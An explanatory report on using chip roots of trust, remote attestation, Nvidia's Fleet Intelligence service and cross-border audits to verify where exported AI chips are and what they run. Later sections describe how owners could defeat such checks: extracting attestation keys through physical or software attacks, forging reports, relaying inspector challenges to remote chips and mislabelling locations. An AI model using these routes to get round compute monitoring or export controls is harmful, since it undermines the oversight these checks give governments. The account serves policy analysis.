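# Hardware roots of trust and cross-border audits as limits on where AI systems can be deployed

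## How a chip proves what it is and what it runs

A hardware root of trust is a secret key and a small amount of fixed code that a manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip can use them to prove its identity to a remote computer and report which software it started with. A cross-border audit is an inspection of a facility in another country by a government, company or international body. Governments, chipmakers and researchers want to use the two together to limit where advanced AI systems run. Some parts of this approach are already on sale or in force as law, while others are only proposals.

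After a chip leaves the country, the exporter and its government have a purchase order, the buyer's written assurances and perhaps a right to visit. None of these shows where the chip is on an ordinary day six months later, or what it is computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of large-scale diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or a user that its export terms do not allow. AI developers have a similar problem with their models. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a developer who places that file on a server abroad has little besides a contract to stop the operator from copying it.

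The same researchers explain why so much of the effort goes into chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms across the world at almost no cost, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. Only a few companies, most of them in countries allied with the United States, can design and make advanced chips. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them affects almost no other electronics.

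### US export controls in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction, and the seller must have it before the goods move. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country, so a dealer in Kuala Lumpur may need a BIS licence to sell a server to a buyer in the same city.

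BIS sorts goods into numbered categories, and two of them matter here. Category 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. Category 4A090 covers the computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes it. A chip falls into 3A090 mainly by its "total processing performance", for which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

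total processing performance = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

Datasheets usually count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice a chip's score is its advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip advertised at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 8,000. Under the February 2025 text, the upper class, 3A090.a, starts at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. A second class, 3A090.b, covers some weaker data-centre chips. A gaming chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls in neither class unless it scores at least 4,800.

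Whether a chip in these categories needs a licence depends on where it is going and who it is for. The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restored earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, but it exempted companies headquartered in the United States. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older documents have "AI", in line with an executive order.) The rule also removed the separate control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American export control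 therefore now reaches AI models mostly through the chips that train and run them.

Export licensing relies on documents. An application for the most powerful chips must include a purchase order and the total processing performance of each item, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. A purchase order is good evidence of a sale but poor evidence of what happened to the goods later. A root of trust is appealing because the chip itself could supply some of that missing evidence.

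### From power-on to a running workload

A server starts in stages, each loading a larger and more changeable piece of software than the one before. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2023. The paper's example machine has three stages: start-up code in read-only memory, then a bootloader, then the operating system's kernel.

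The code in read-only memory, together with a secret key, is the root of trust. Nothing runs before it, so nothing in the machine can check it. Someone outside, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it, and every later check is only as reliable as that assurance.

From here the machine can proceed in two ways, and many machines use both. The first, secure boot, relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key signs a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The fixed code holds the public key of an approved signer, checks the signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), and runs it only if the signature is valid. Secure boot keeps out unapproved firmware, but by itself it gives a remote party no record of what happened. It also accepts an old approved version with a known flaw, unless the manufacturer has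 blocked old versions.

Measured boot records what software loads but doesn't block any of it. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. If even one bit of the file changes, so does the hash. Before the fixed code hands control to the bootloader, it computes the bootloader's hash and stores it. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Engineers call each stored hash a measurement.

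The record is only useful if a piece of software cannot rewrite its own entry. One widespread solution is a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip with registers that accept additions and no deletions. When a new measurement *m* arrives, the register's value *R* changes to

*R*(new) = hash(*R*(old), *m*)

If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the fixed code measures the replacement before it runs. The attacker's code can then add entries, but it cannot remove the one that reveals the replacement, and no feasible addition will return the register to the value that a clean start produces. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the module takes no measurements itself and relies on other components to supply them. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the first code to run.

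On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory, including a customer's data or an AI developer's weights. Confidential computing protects against this by running workloads inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory and code the hardware shields from the machine's operator. AI workloads are harder to protect because they pass from the main processor to an accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the arithmetic, and the path between the two must also be shielded. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the Trusted Platform Module specification, describes how newer accelerators encrypt that traffic all the way into the shielded environment, so that the host operating system handles only ciphertext. A malicious host can still learn something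 from side channels, which are indirect traces such as the timing of operations.

This equipment is ordinary. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares roots of trust in Nvidia's Hopper chips, Google's TPU v5p and Microsoft's Cerberus system. Cloud companies wanted them for routine security before anyone proposed them as a tool of export policy.

### One attestation, step by step

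In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and software, and a distant party checks it. At the factory, the manufacturer either generates a key pair outside the chip and copies it in, or has the chip generate its own pair so that the private key never leaves it. The second method gives fewer people a chance to steal the private key. In both cases, the manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

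A developer might leave an encrypted model on a server abroad and keep the decryption key at home. Birkholz and colleagues list this arrangement among the standard uses of attestation.

1. The verifier, the party that will check the chip's statement, picks a large random number *n* that it has never used before and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip joins *n* to its measurements *m* and signs both with its private key: *s* = sign(*n*, *m*).
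3. The chip returns *m* and *s* along with its certificate.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the chip's public key up to a manufacturer's key that it already holds and trusts. It then checks the signature *s* and confirms that *n* is the number it sent.
5. The verifier compares *m* with the reference values, which are the hashes that approved firmware should produce.
6. The verifier signs its finding and passes it to the relying party, the one who has to make a decision. Here that is the developer's key server, which releases the decryption key or withholds it.

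Each check prevents a particular fraud. Without the random number, an operator could save a good report, install bad firmware and then send the saved report. Without the certificate chain, a program on an ordinary laptop could imitate the chip. The developer must also encrypt the released key so that only the attested environment can decrypt it, because otherwise the operator could intercept the key in transit.

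Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a relying party to get a verifier's finding about a chip. In the passport model, the chip collects a signed finding from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the chip's raw report and forwards it to the verifier. Either way, someone has to run the verifier, and across a border it matters a good deal who that is. Nvidia, for instance, runs an attestation service for its own chips. The manufacturer usually supplies both the certificate and the reference values, so a relying party that trusts the outcome is trusting the manufacturer for at least those two things.

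In a successful exchange, the random number proves that the chip signed its report after the challenge arrived, but the measurements in the report may be older, since a chip may have stored them at start-up weeks earlier. The machine's state can also change a moment after the chip sends the report. If the verifier is unreachable, the relying party has no finding and may not know whether the cause was fraud or a broken cable. A cautious relying party will treat the chip as unapproved in either case.

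A matching hash shows that the chip runs the expected software, but not that the software is any good. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only if it is tied to an audit of the code or to a public copy that outsiders can inspect. If a state compels a cloud provider to install a compromised version and approve its hash, attestation will correctly confirm that the compromised version is running. The group suggests a single vetted audit that all customers rely on and a public log that stops an operator from swapping in a different build unnoticed, but neither guarantees that anyone competent has read the code.

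Everything above also assumes that the private key stays secret. The likely attacker in most uses of attestation is a remote intruder, but in export control it may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to the machine and as much time as he likes. Birkholz and colleagues describe levels of protection that range from ordinary software isolation to specialised hardware that resists an attacker who opens the chip package or disturbs its power supply. The upper end of that range is the relevant one for export control. Researchers have already obtained attestation keys from commercial processors by physical means.

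### Five questions about a chip abroad

A government interested in an exported chip would like to know which chip it is, what firmware it runs, where it is, who uses it, and what they are computing. Attestation directly establishes the first two and helps with the other three to varying degrees.

The certificate identifies the chip, because the manufacturer tied the certified key to one unit. A verifier can tell one licensed accelerator from another of the same model, but only if it has a list of exported serial numbers. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network and gains little from knowing that a stranger's laptop is genuine and healthy. Similarly, knowing that an AI chip is genuine doesn't help much, because a smuggled chip is genuine too. The measurements and reference values cover the firmware.

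A chip's report doesn't show where the chip is, because neither the key nor the hashes change when the server moves across a border. The same chip would return an equally valid report in Singapore or Shenzhen. Locating it requires evidence that depends on geography, such as the time a signed reply takes to reach a server at a known location, or an in-person inspection.

The chip's registers don't record who uses it, which depends on contracts and company ownership. A data centre may rent capacity to a firm in one country whose parent company is in another. Only customer records show this, so somebody has to check them.

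Attestation can partly show what users are computing. If the chain of measurements extends to the application, the verifier learns which program is running. But the same general-purpose training program can produce a harmless or a dangerous model, depending on the data, and its hash is the same in both cases. O'Gara and colleagues think that chips could report properties such as a workload's size or running time without exposing the weights, though they treat the methods as open research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list as unsolved the problem of confirming which code a chip runs, and where its model and data are, when the operator is trying to disguise them. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is a working paper from the research institute RAND and has not had formal peer review.

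Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that no undeclared computing exists. This distinction applies to all five questions. Attestation helps with the first task. A chip in a hidden data centre never receives a challenge or sends a report, and the verifier can infer something from the missing report only if it already knows that the chip exists and should be responding.

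### Reporting a fact and enforcing a rule

Attestation reports what a chip is and what it runs, but does not by itself stop anyone from doing anything. If no one looks at the results, security is no better than before. To enforce a rule, a remote party can withhold something the chip's user needs, as the developer does with the decryption key, or the chip itself can block operation, as it does under secure boot when firmware lacks an approved signature. O'Gara and colleagues apply the same division to policy, where a chip might report its location to a regulator or switch itself off in a forbidden country.

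Withholding drivers or models from a chip that fails attestation works only while its user still needs them. If a diverted chip already has a full set of drivers and runs an openly available model, failing attestation has no effect. Building the refusal into the chip itself would solve this problem but create a worse one, because whoever controls the refusal could disable another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. O'Gara and colleagues see a possible bargain for buyers, in which regulators who could reliably see where chips are might feel less need to extend export controls to more countries. The researchers concede, however, that a government would need extremely high confidence before it rolled back existing controls.

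False alarms matter in both cases. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one faulty attestation can cause working hardware worth millions to be rejected, because a large AI computer contains hundreds of racks and tolerates few missing parts. Operators who have had a few false alarms will want a way to override the check, and smugglers would look for that override too.

Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone interfered with it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent the interference, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the case, but engineers rarely claim to have achieved this against a state with a good laboratory. Baker and colleagues still list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that nobody has yet designed. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve, but it helps only once someone sees the signs of interference.

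### Audits across a border

Checking a seal in a foreign data centre requires entering the building, and a government's officials have no general right to enter buildings in another country. Four things define a cross-border audit and largely determine its value: who inspects, on whose territory, under what legal right, and what happens if the other side refuses.

The inspector may be a government official, an employee of the chipmaker, a private auditor or an international body. The state where the data centre is located can permit, supervise or forbid the visit, whatever the owner prefers. The legal right to inspect can come from a treaty, the host state's law, a sales contract or a condition on an export licence. These sources differ in strength. A contract, for example, binds the buyer but not the buyer's government.

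A right to inspect has force only if refusing it has consequences. Baker and colleagues draw on nuclear non-proliferation, where others may presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has something to hide. They note that an agreement could also make refusal itself a violation, so the inspecting side would not have to prove what an inspection would have found.

American export law already contains a modest version of this. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter that ships AI chips to a foreign data centre must obtain information about the checks the data centre makes on its own customers. Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information a little more mildly, as a warning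 sign that the exporter must resolve before it goes ahead. The inspector here is a private company, and its method is closer to a questionnaire than to a visit. The data centre is abroad, and American law binds the exporter much more easily than the host. The exporter has a legal right to check only what the data centre agrees to as a condition of sale.

The main penalty for not responding is losing the next shipment of chips. This strongly deters a data centre that plans to expand, but does little to deter a buyer who already has all the chips he wants.

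## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence: attestation required of foreign cloud providers

Nvidia Fleet Intelligence is a free service that monitors graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. It tracks their temperature, faults and power use, and on newer GPUs it also runs a remote attestation once a day. Nvidia first offered it as an optional aid to maintenance. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they can show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are.

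### From optional service to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves and use to find overheating chips, failing parts and servers with inconsistent settings. The announcement didn't mention exports, but Reuters reported that month that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in. The Decoder reported that it does this by measuring network delays, without using GPS. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the accuracy is similar to that of IP geolocation, which websites use to guess a visitor's location from an internet address.

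Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out at the time that a tool customers may decline is a poor defence against smugglers. An honest data centre might install it for the maintenance data, but a dealer who planned to send servers to China would leave it out, as any customer was free to do.

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. In early November it first made enrolment compulsory, for cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies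 that did not enrol.

The 30 November announcement extended the duty to all neoclouds outside the United States. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that it came eleven days after BIS's rule on remote access to chips took effect, and one day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to meet House committees in private. Lawmakers wanted to know whether the company had done enough to keep its best processors out of China.

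Buyers have a practical reason to adopt the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said his company would adopt the tool at once if promising to use it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. He worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

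The requirement covers neoclouds, but diverted chips do not always pass through them. C4ADS, a nonprofit that studied transactions from 2022 to 2025, found restricted processors reaching China through research initiatives and shell companies, among other routes. A shell company that buys servers supposedly for its own use isn't a neocloud, so the announcement doesn't require it to install anything.

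### How a check runs

The operator installs a small background program, the agent, on each server that contains GPUs. Nvidia has published the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence (pkg.go.dev, *Fleet Intelligence agent*), so anyone may read, change and redistribute it. To enrol a server, the operator obtains a token from Nvidia and gives it to the agent, which exchanges it for credentials. The agent then stores several addresses at Nvidia, including one for a "nonce" (Nvidia, *Usage*), presumably the fresh random number that each attestation needs.

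The agent mostly sends ordinary monitoring data. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes how readings pass from the GPU to its driver, then through two layers of Nvidia management software on the server, and then to the agent. All of this software runs on a machine that the operator controls. By default, the agent sends health data every minute and an inventory every hour, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*.

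Attestation runs every 24 hours by default, but the operator can choose another interval of at least five minutes or request an extra check. The agent requests measurements from the GPU, which signs them. Nvidia says the GPU signs with on-device certificates based on Nvidia's root of trust, though strictly speaking it signs with the chip's private key. The agent only carries the signed package, so an operator who rewrote the agent could suppress a measurement but could not forge one without the chip's key.

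The agent sends the package to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which acts as the verifier. The service compares the measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of the values that approved firmware should produce. Nvidia generates these manifests as part of its builds of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts up a GPU, so a GPU with altered firmware has no manifest to match. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which displays the result on the operator's dashboard.

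For an audit, the operator can export the dashboard's inventory as a spreadsheet, but anyone can edit that file. Nvidia's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, describe a better option added in version 1.5 of the service, a PDF of the inventory that carries Nvidia's digital signature. If an operator deleted a row or changed a serial number in the PDF, the signature would no longer match.

The signature cannot correct errors in the underlying data. In version 1.3, Nvidia fixed a fault that had given Blackwell-generation GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers in the inventory. Such duplicates matter much more to an auditor matching each chip with an export licence than to an engineer looking for an overheating chip.

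### Which chips it covers, and how many

Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre GPUs, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service monitors Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, without attestation, although Hopper has a hardware root of trust. It also monitors the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips without attestation, and has accepted them since version 1.4. For all three, the report of what is installed comes through the operator's own software, and the chip provides no daily signature to confirm it.

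The chips that investigators have caught being moved are older models. C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs through regional trade routes. Fleet Intelligence could not have attested any of them because they use the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace architectures. This gap will shrink as operators replace old equipment, but a Hopper chip bought in 2024 may stay useful for years.

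Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the setup guide for one family of Linux systems, states that the agent's attestation works only on machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. A neocloud that rents machines in confidential-computing mode to a cautious AI developer would therefore have no daily attestation from them through Fleet Intelligence. It could honestly explain the gap this way, but a dishonest provider could falsely give the same explanation.

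Nvidia says that the service covers over 100,000 GPUs and that the number is growing. In October 2025, the company announced that a single planned American supercomputer, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The data-centre projects Nvidia had announced by November 2025 totalled 5 million GPUs, according to VectorShift's second-hand summary of the company's results. 100,000 GPUs would be 2% of that total, though the total counts planned GPUs rather than installed ones.

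Sales give a rough lower bound on how many chips exist. According to VectorShift, Nvidia took in $51 billion from data centres in a single quarter of 2025, including $8.2 billion from networking equipment. If each GPU brought in $100,000, a deliberately high figure that keeps the estimate low, the remaining $42.8 billion would correspond to about 428,000 GPUs. On this estimate, Fleet Intelligence covers, in total, about a quarter as many GPUs as Nvidia sold in those three months.

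The share that matters for export control is even smaller, because the 100,000 can include Hopper chips, which get no attestation, and chips in the United States, which need no export licence. Nvidia's announcement gave no breakdown by generation or country. The new requirement should raise the number, but for now it is mainly evidence that the software works on large fleets.

### What a pass proves

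Suppose a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur has bought 1,000 Blackwell GPUs under licence, and its dashboard shows 1,000 successful attestations. If the signing keys have stayed secret, an auditor has good evidence that 1,000 genuine Nvidia chips, running firmware that Nvidia built, responded through that company's account within the past day.

If the dashboard shows that 940 of 1,000 chips passed, the other 60 may be broken, under maintenance, in confidential-computing mode or on their way to another country. The operator can remove the agent with a single command and cancel a server's enrolment with another, after which the agent sends nothing to Nvidia. The operator can also switch off attestation and leave monitoring on. Nvidia designed these options for customers who own their machines and may have good reasons to use them. The options suit a maintenance tool, but an audit needs a rule on how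 long a chip may go without reporting and who must explain the gap.

The service keeps some of the records such a rule would need. A chart shows the percentage of machines online over the previous ten days. Since version 1.7, an operator can have long-offline machines automatically removed from view, but they still appear in inventory reports, and the service logs each removal. It retains data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, although the operator can change the period. An auditor who also had the shipping records could therefore reconstruct much of a year's history. Without those records, the auditor could not detect a server that the buyer never enrolled.

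As with any attestation, a pass reveals nothing about the customer using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing a single component. All 1,000 GPUs in Kuala Lumpur could be sound, correctly located and running around the clock for a customer barred by American rules. The monitoring data would show how heavily the chips were used, but not who was using them. The manifests would not help identify the work either, because they describe the GPU's firmware and not the AI model a customer loads later.

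Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their computing services to customers outside China. Fleet Intelligence cannot measure this percentage.

### Where the location comes from

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verifying location as well as identity, but the pass contains no location. The service's documentation clearly shows one source of geographic information, the "compute zone" to which each server can belong. The guide to version 1.1 uses data centres, states and countries as examples of zones. The operator names the zone when he enrols the server, and a server without one appears as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory*. If he later re-enrols the server without naming a zone, the agent keeps the old name, so a server that moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen could go on reporting "Malaysia" indefinitely.

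Such a label is only the buyer's assurance in electronic form. Nvidia's signature on the PDF would prove that the report came from Nvidia unaltered, but not that the operator's label is true. The service also has separate fields for the location of a machine and a compute zone, and the release notes do not explain how it fills them. It may use the network delays that Reuters reported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* describes the result as an approximate location.

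An operator can type in any location, but he cannot change the physical limits on a timed reply. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said how it will verify location in audits. Until it does, an auditor has reason to trust Fleet Intelligence much more to identify a chip than to locate it.

### Nvidia as both maker and verifier

Nvidia designs the chip, certifies its key, writes the firmware, generates the manifest, runs the attestation service and signs the final report. A mistake or break-in at Nvidia could therefore affect every step, and outsiders might not notice. Nvidia also has mixed incentives, because it loses a customer if it exposes a diversion but risks penalties and a quarrel with Congress if it overlooks one.

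Customers who verify Nvidia GPUs through another company still depend on Nvidia. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, forwards the evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia's own service and relies on Nvidia's verdict. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result.

This arrangement is defensible because Nvidia knows what its firmware should look like, and any other verifier would have to get the reference values from Nvidia anyway. BIS could still reduce its dependence on Nvidia by demanding the signed measurements and comparing them with the reference values on its own computers. It would then have to trust Nvidia's certificates and manifests, but not its daily handling of the results. Outsiders can already inspect the agent's code to see what data it collects, which is useful to a buyer who fears spying but does not let the buyer inspect the firmware inside the chip.

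### Deadlines, penalties and site visits

Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Its announcement doesn't specify whether neoclouds must enrol the chips they already own, whether BIS will see the data directly or only through the customer, or how an audit will proceed. Until Nvidia settles these points, a neocloud that delays compliance has not clearly broken any rule.

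The requirement is also company policy, not law. Nvidia can soften it, grant exceptions or drop it when political attention moves on, unless Congress passes the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks a legal requirement. Nvidia can pressure companies mainly by withholding chips, which works only on those that want more. It has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers.

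Nvidia also promises to continue visiting customers after delivery to check that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Inspectors can be deceived on such visits. American prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged plan was to show inspectors dummy server shells while the real servers went elsewhere.

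Attestation and site visits could make up for each other's weaknesses. A simple dummy server has no Nvidia key and cannot sign a challenge, so an inspector who demanded a fresh attestation from each server in the room would catch it. A more careful smuggler could connect the dummy to a genuine chip in another country and relay the challenge to it, so the inspector would also have to check the cables or time the replies. Nvidia does not say in its announcement whether its inspectors make any such checks or mainly count servers.

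### Nvidia's denial of kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia stated in its December 2025 announcement that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would let someone bypass its security. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report published by The Standard, says that China's top cybersecurity regulator had already summoned the company for questioning about possible backdoors. It also cites software experts who thought Nvidia could build location verification without weakening its products' security.

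The design of Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's statement about the hardware. The location estimate comes from software on the server and from the network, and the agent can read a GPU's state but cannot change its settings. Buyers still have to take the statement largely on trust, because the published code covers only the agent. Nvidia called the software "opt-in" in the same announcement, but that description no longer applies to the neoclouds that must now install it.

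The lack of a kill switch also limits what the service can do about diversion, because a GPU that fails a check keeps working. The failure appears on a dashboard and in a report, and someone at Nvidia or BIS may then ask questions or hold back the next delivery.

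## When the machine's owner can defeat the attestation

A passing result from Fleet Intelligence is good evidence only while the chip's signing key stays secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted attestation keys, or the secrets used to derive them, from Intel and AMD server processors.

### A protection designed for cloud customers

Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who don't want to trust the cloud's software or staff. The expected attacker is usually an administrator using software, and the building's guards and cameras make it hard for him to open the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. The cloud company also has a strong incentive to catch a dishonest employee, since it could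 lose many customers after one public theft.

In export control, the party suspected of a violation owns the building where the server is kept and employs the guards. It can also wait for someone to publish a new attack and then try it on a server it bought years earlier. The same problem would arise under a treaty between rival states, where the owners would be better funded.

Trusted execution environments were once used for a purpose closer to this one. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists copy protection on desktop computers among the uses of SGX, an early Intel version of the technology. Copy protection has to work even when the computer's owner tries to defeat it. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, and the market for the technology moved to the cloud.

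The Ritual engineer argues that buyers confuse custody with what chipmakers supply, which is encrypted memory and a signed report about software. Custody means who physically controls the machine and whether anyone has tampered with it. He points out that an attestation from an Intel server in Google's cloud carries no signature from Google, so it looks exactly like one from a server in his basement. Microsoft's cloud does add its own signature.

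### What researchers broke

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers using physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays that the attacker must also control the operating system, which the machine's owner already does.

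The finding also affects Nvidia. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so an operator with stolen processor keys can run an AI workload unprotected while the customer believes it is shielded. Because the stolen keys belonged to the main processor and not the GPU, they would not by themselves let an operator forge the GPU signatures that Fleet Intelligence checks every day. But an operator could use them to defeat the confidential computing that a developer relies on to protect model weights abroad.

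*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports a software-only attack that recovered the secret root seed of an AMD EPYC Milan server processor. The chip derives its attestation keys from this seed, so the attack made it possible to forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. Milan is the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP, the company's current form of confidential computing.

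Assurances about newer hardware have not lasted long. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (22 October 2025) analysed two earlier physical attacks that cost between $50 and $1,000, and correctly noted that they did not directly apply to servers with the latest type of memory. TEE.fail, published six days later, described an attack that works on those servers.

### What the chipmakers promise

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a RAND report's conclusion that Nvidia's existing features "do not protect the operation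 of the GPU itself from physical attack".

A manufacturer that calls an attack "out of scope" has made no promise to defend against it, though it may still do so. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD put that attack outside its threat model too, but released firmware against it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. AMD's threat model also excludes known side channels.

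Intel's limits are harder to follow because they differ by product. In its white paper on TDX, which provides confidential computing for whole virtual machines, Intel claims some added defence against physical attacks on memory, including capturing and modifying its contents, but none against replaying old contents. For SGX on large servers, Intel claims only limited confidentiality against a physical attacker. A buyer would have to read each product's documents to learn how far to trust its attestation.

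Many buyers evidently had not noticed that Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their secure enclaves protect against. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, counts more than a dozen organisations whose public assurances about the technology were confusing, misleading or false. It quotes the security researcher HD Moore's surprise that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The manufacturers did publish the exclusion. It is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, but it is a serious gap for a government that wants to verify what foreign owners do with their own machines.

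AMD answered the Milan finding differently because the attack did not require physical access. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) describes the first part of the work as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reproduce a reply in which an AMD expert saw no need to act on the recovery of the root seed, because it depends on that earlier flaw. This is a fair answer for an operator who keeps servers up to date, but an owner who wants to cheat chooses the firmware and has no reason to choose the safest version.

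### What a leaked key does to each claim

A laptop with a chip's leaked signing key can answer a verifier's challenge as if it were that chip. The fresh random number in the challenge still proves that someone signed the report after the challenge arrived, but it doesn't prove that the chip signed it.

How far a stolen key undermines identity checks depends on whether the verifier knows which processors to expect. Keysight notes that each Intel processor has its own key, so one theft compromises only one processor's identity. But if the verifier accepts any genuine processor, the thief can use that key to impersonate any number of machines. The researchers behind one of the earlier attacks therefore recommended that open networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. A verifier with a list of exported serial numbers is harder to fool. To hide the removal of 60 chips from a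 licensed fleet of 1,000, the owner would need 60 keys, and if he used one key in two places, the verifier might notice the same chip responding twice.

The firmware claim fails completely, because the forger can copy the reference values into his report regardless of what the machine is running. A careless verifier may accept a report even without the correct values. TEE.fail demonstrates this with a report whose measurements were nonsensical but which still passed Intel's standard check at its highest trust level.

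Forged attestations do the most lasting damage to secrecy, because a developer cannot recall copied weights, while a verifier can correct a false inventory once it discovers the fraud. If a developer's key server accepts a forged report, it will send the model's decryption key to the forger. Something similar happened in a demonstration, when a test network run by the blockchain project Secret Network gave a shared secret to a machine with a forged attestation.

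Extra checks can protect a server's identity without protecting the secrets in its hardware. Meta told Ars Technica that WhatsApp's servers had extra protections that would stop an attacker with stolen keys from impersonating them. Wombatech reports that the company did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

### Revocation, updates and new hardware

A verifier revokes a leaked key by adding it to a list and rejecting every report signed with it. The verifier must first learn of the leak, and it can't distinguish a forged signature from a genuine one. Revocation therefore works well when the leak is exposed by a confession, a raid or careless use of the same key on more than one machine, but poorly when the owner keeps the leak secret.

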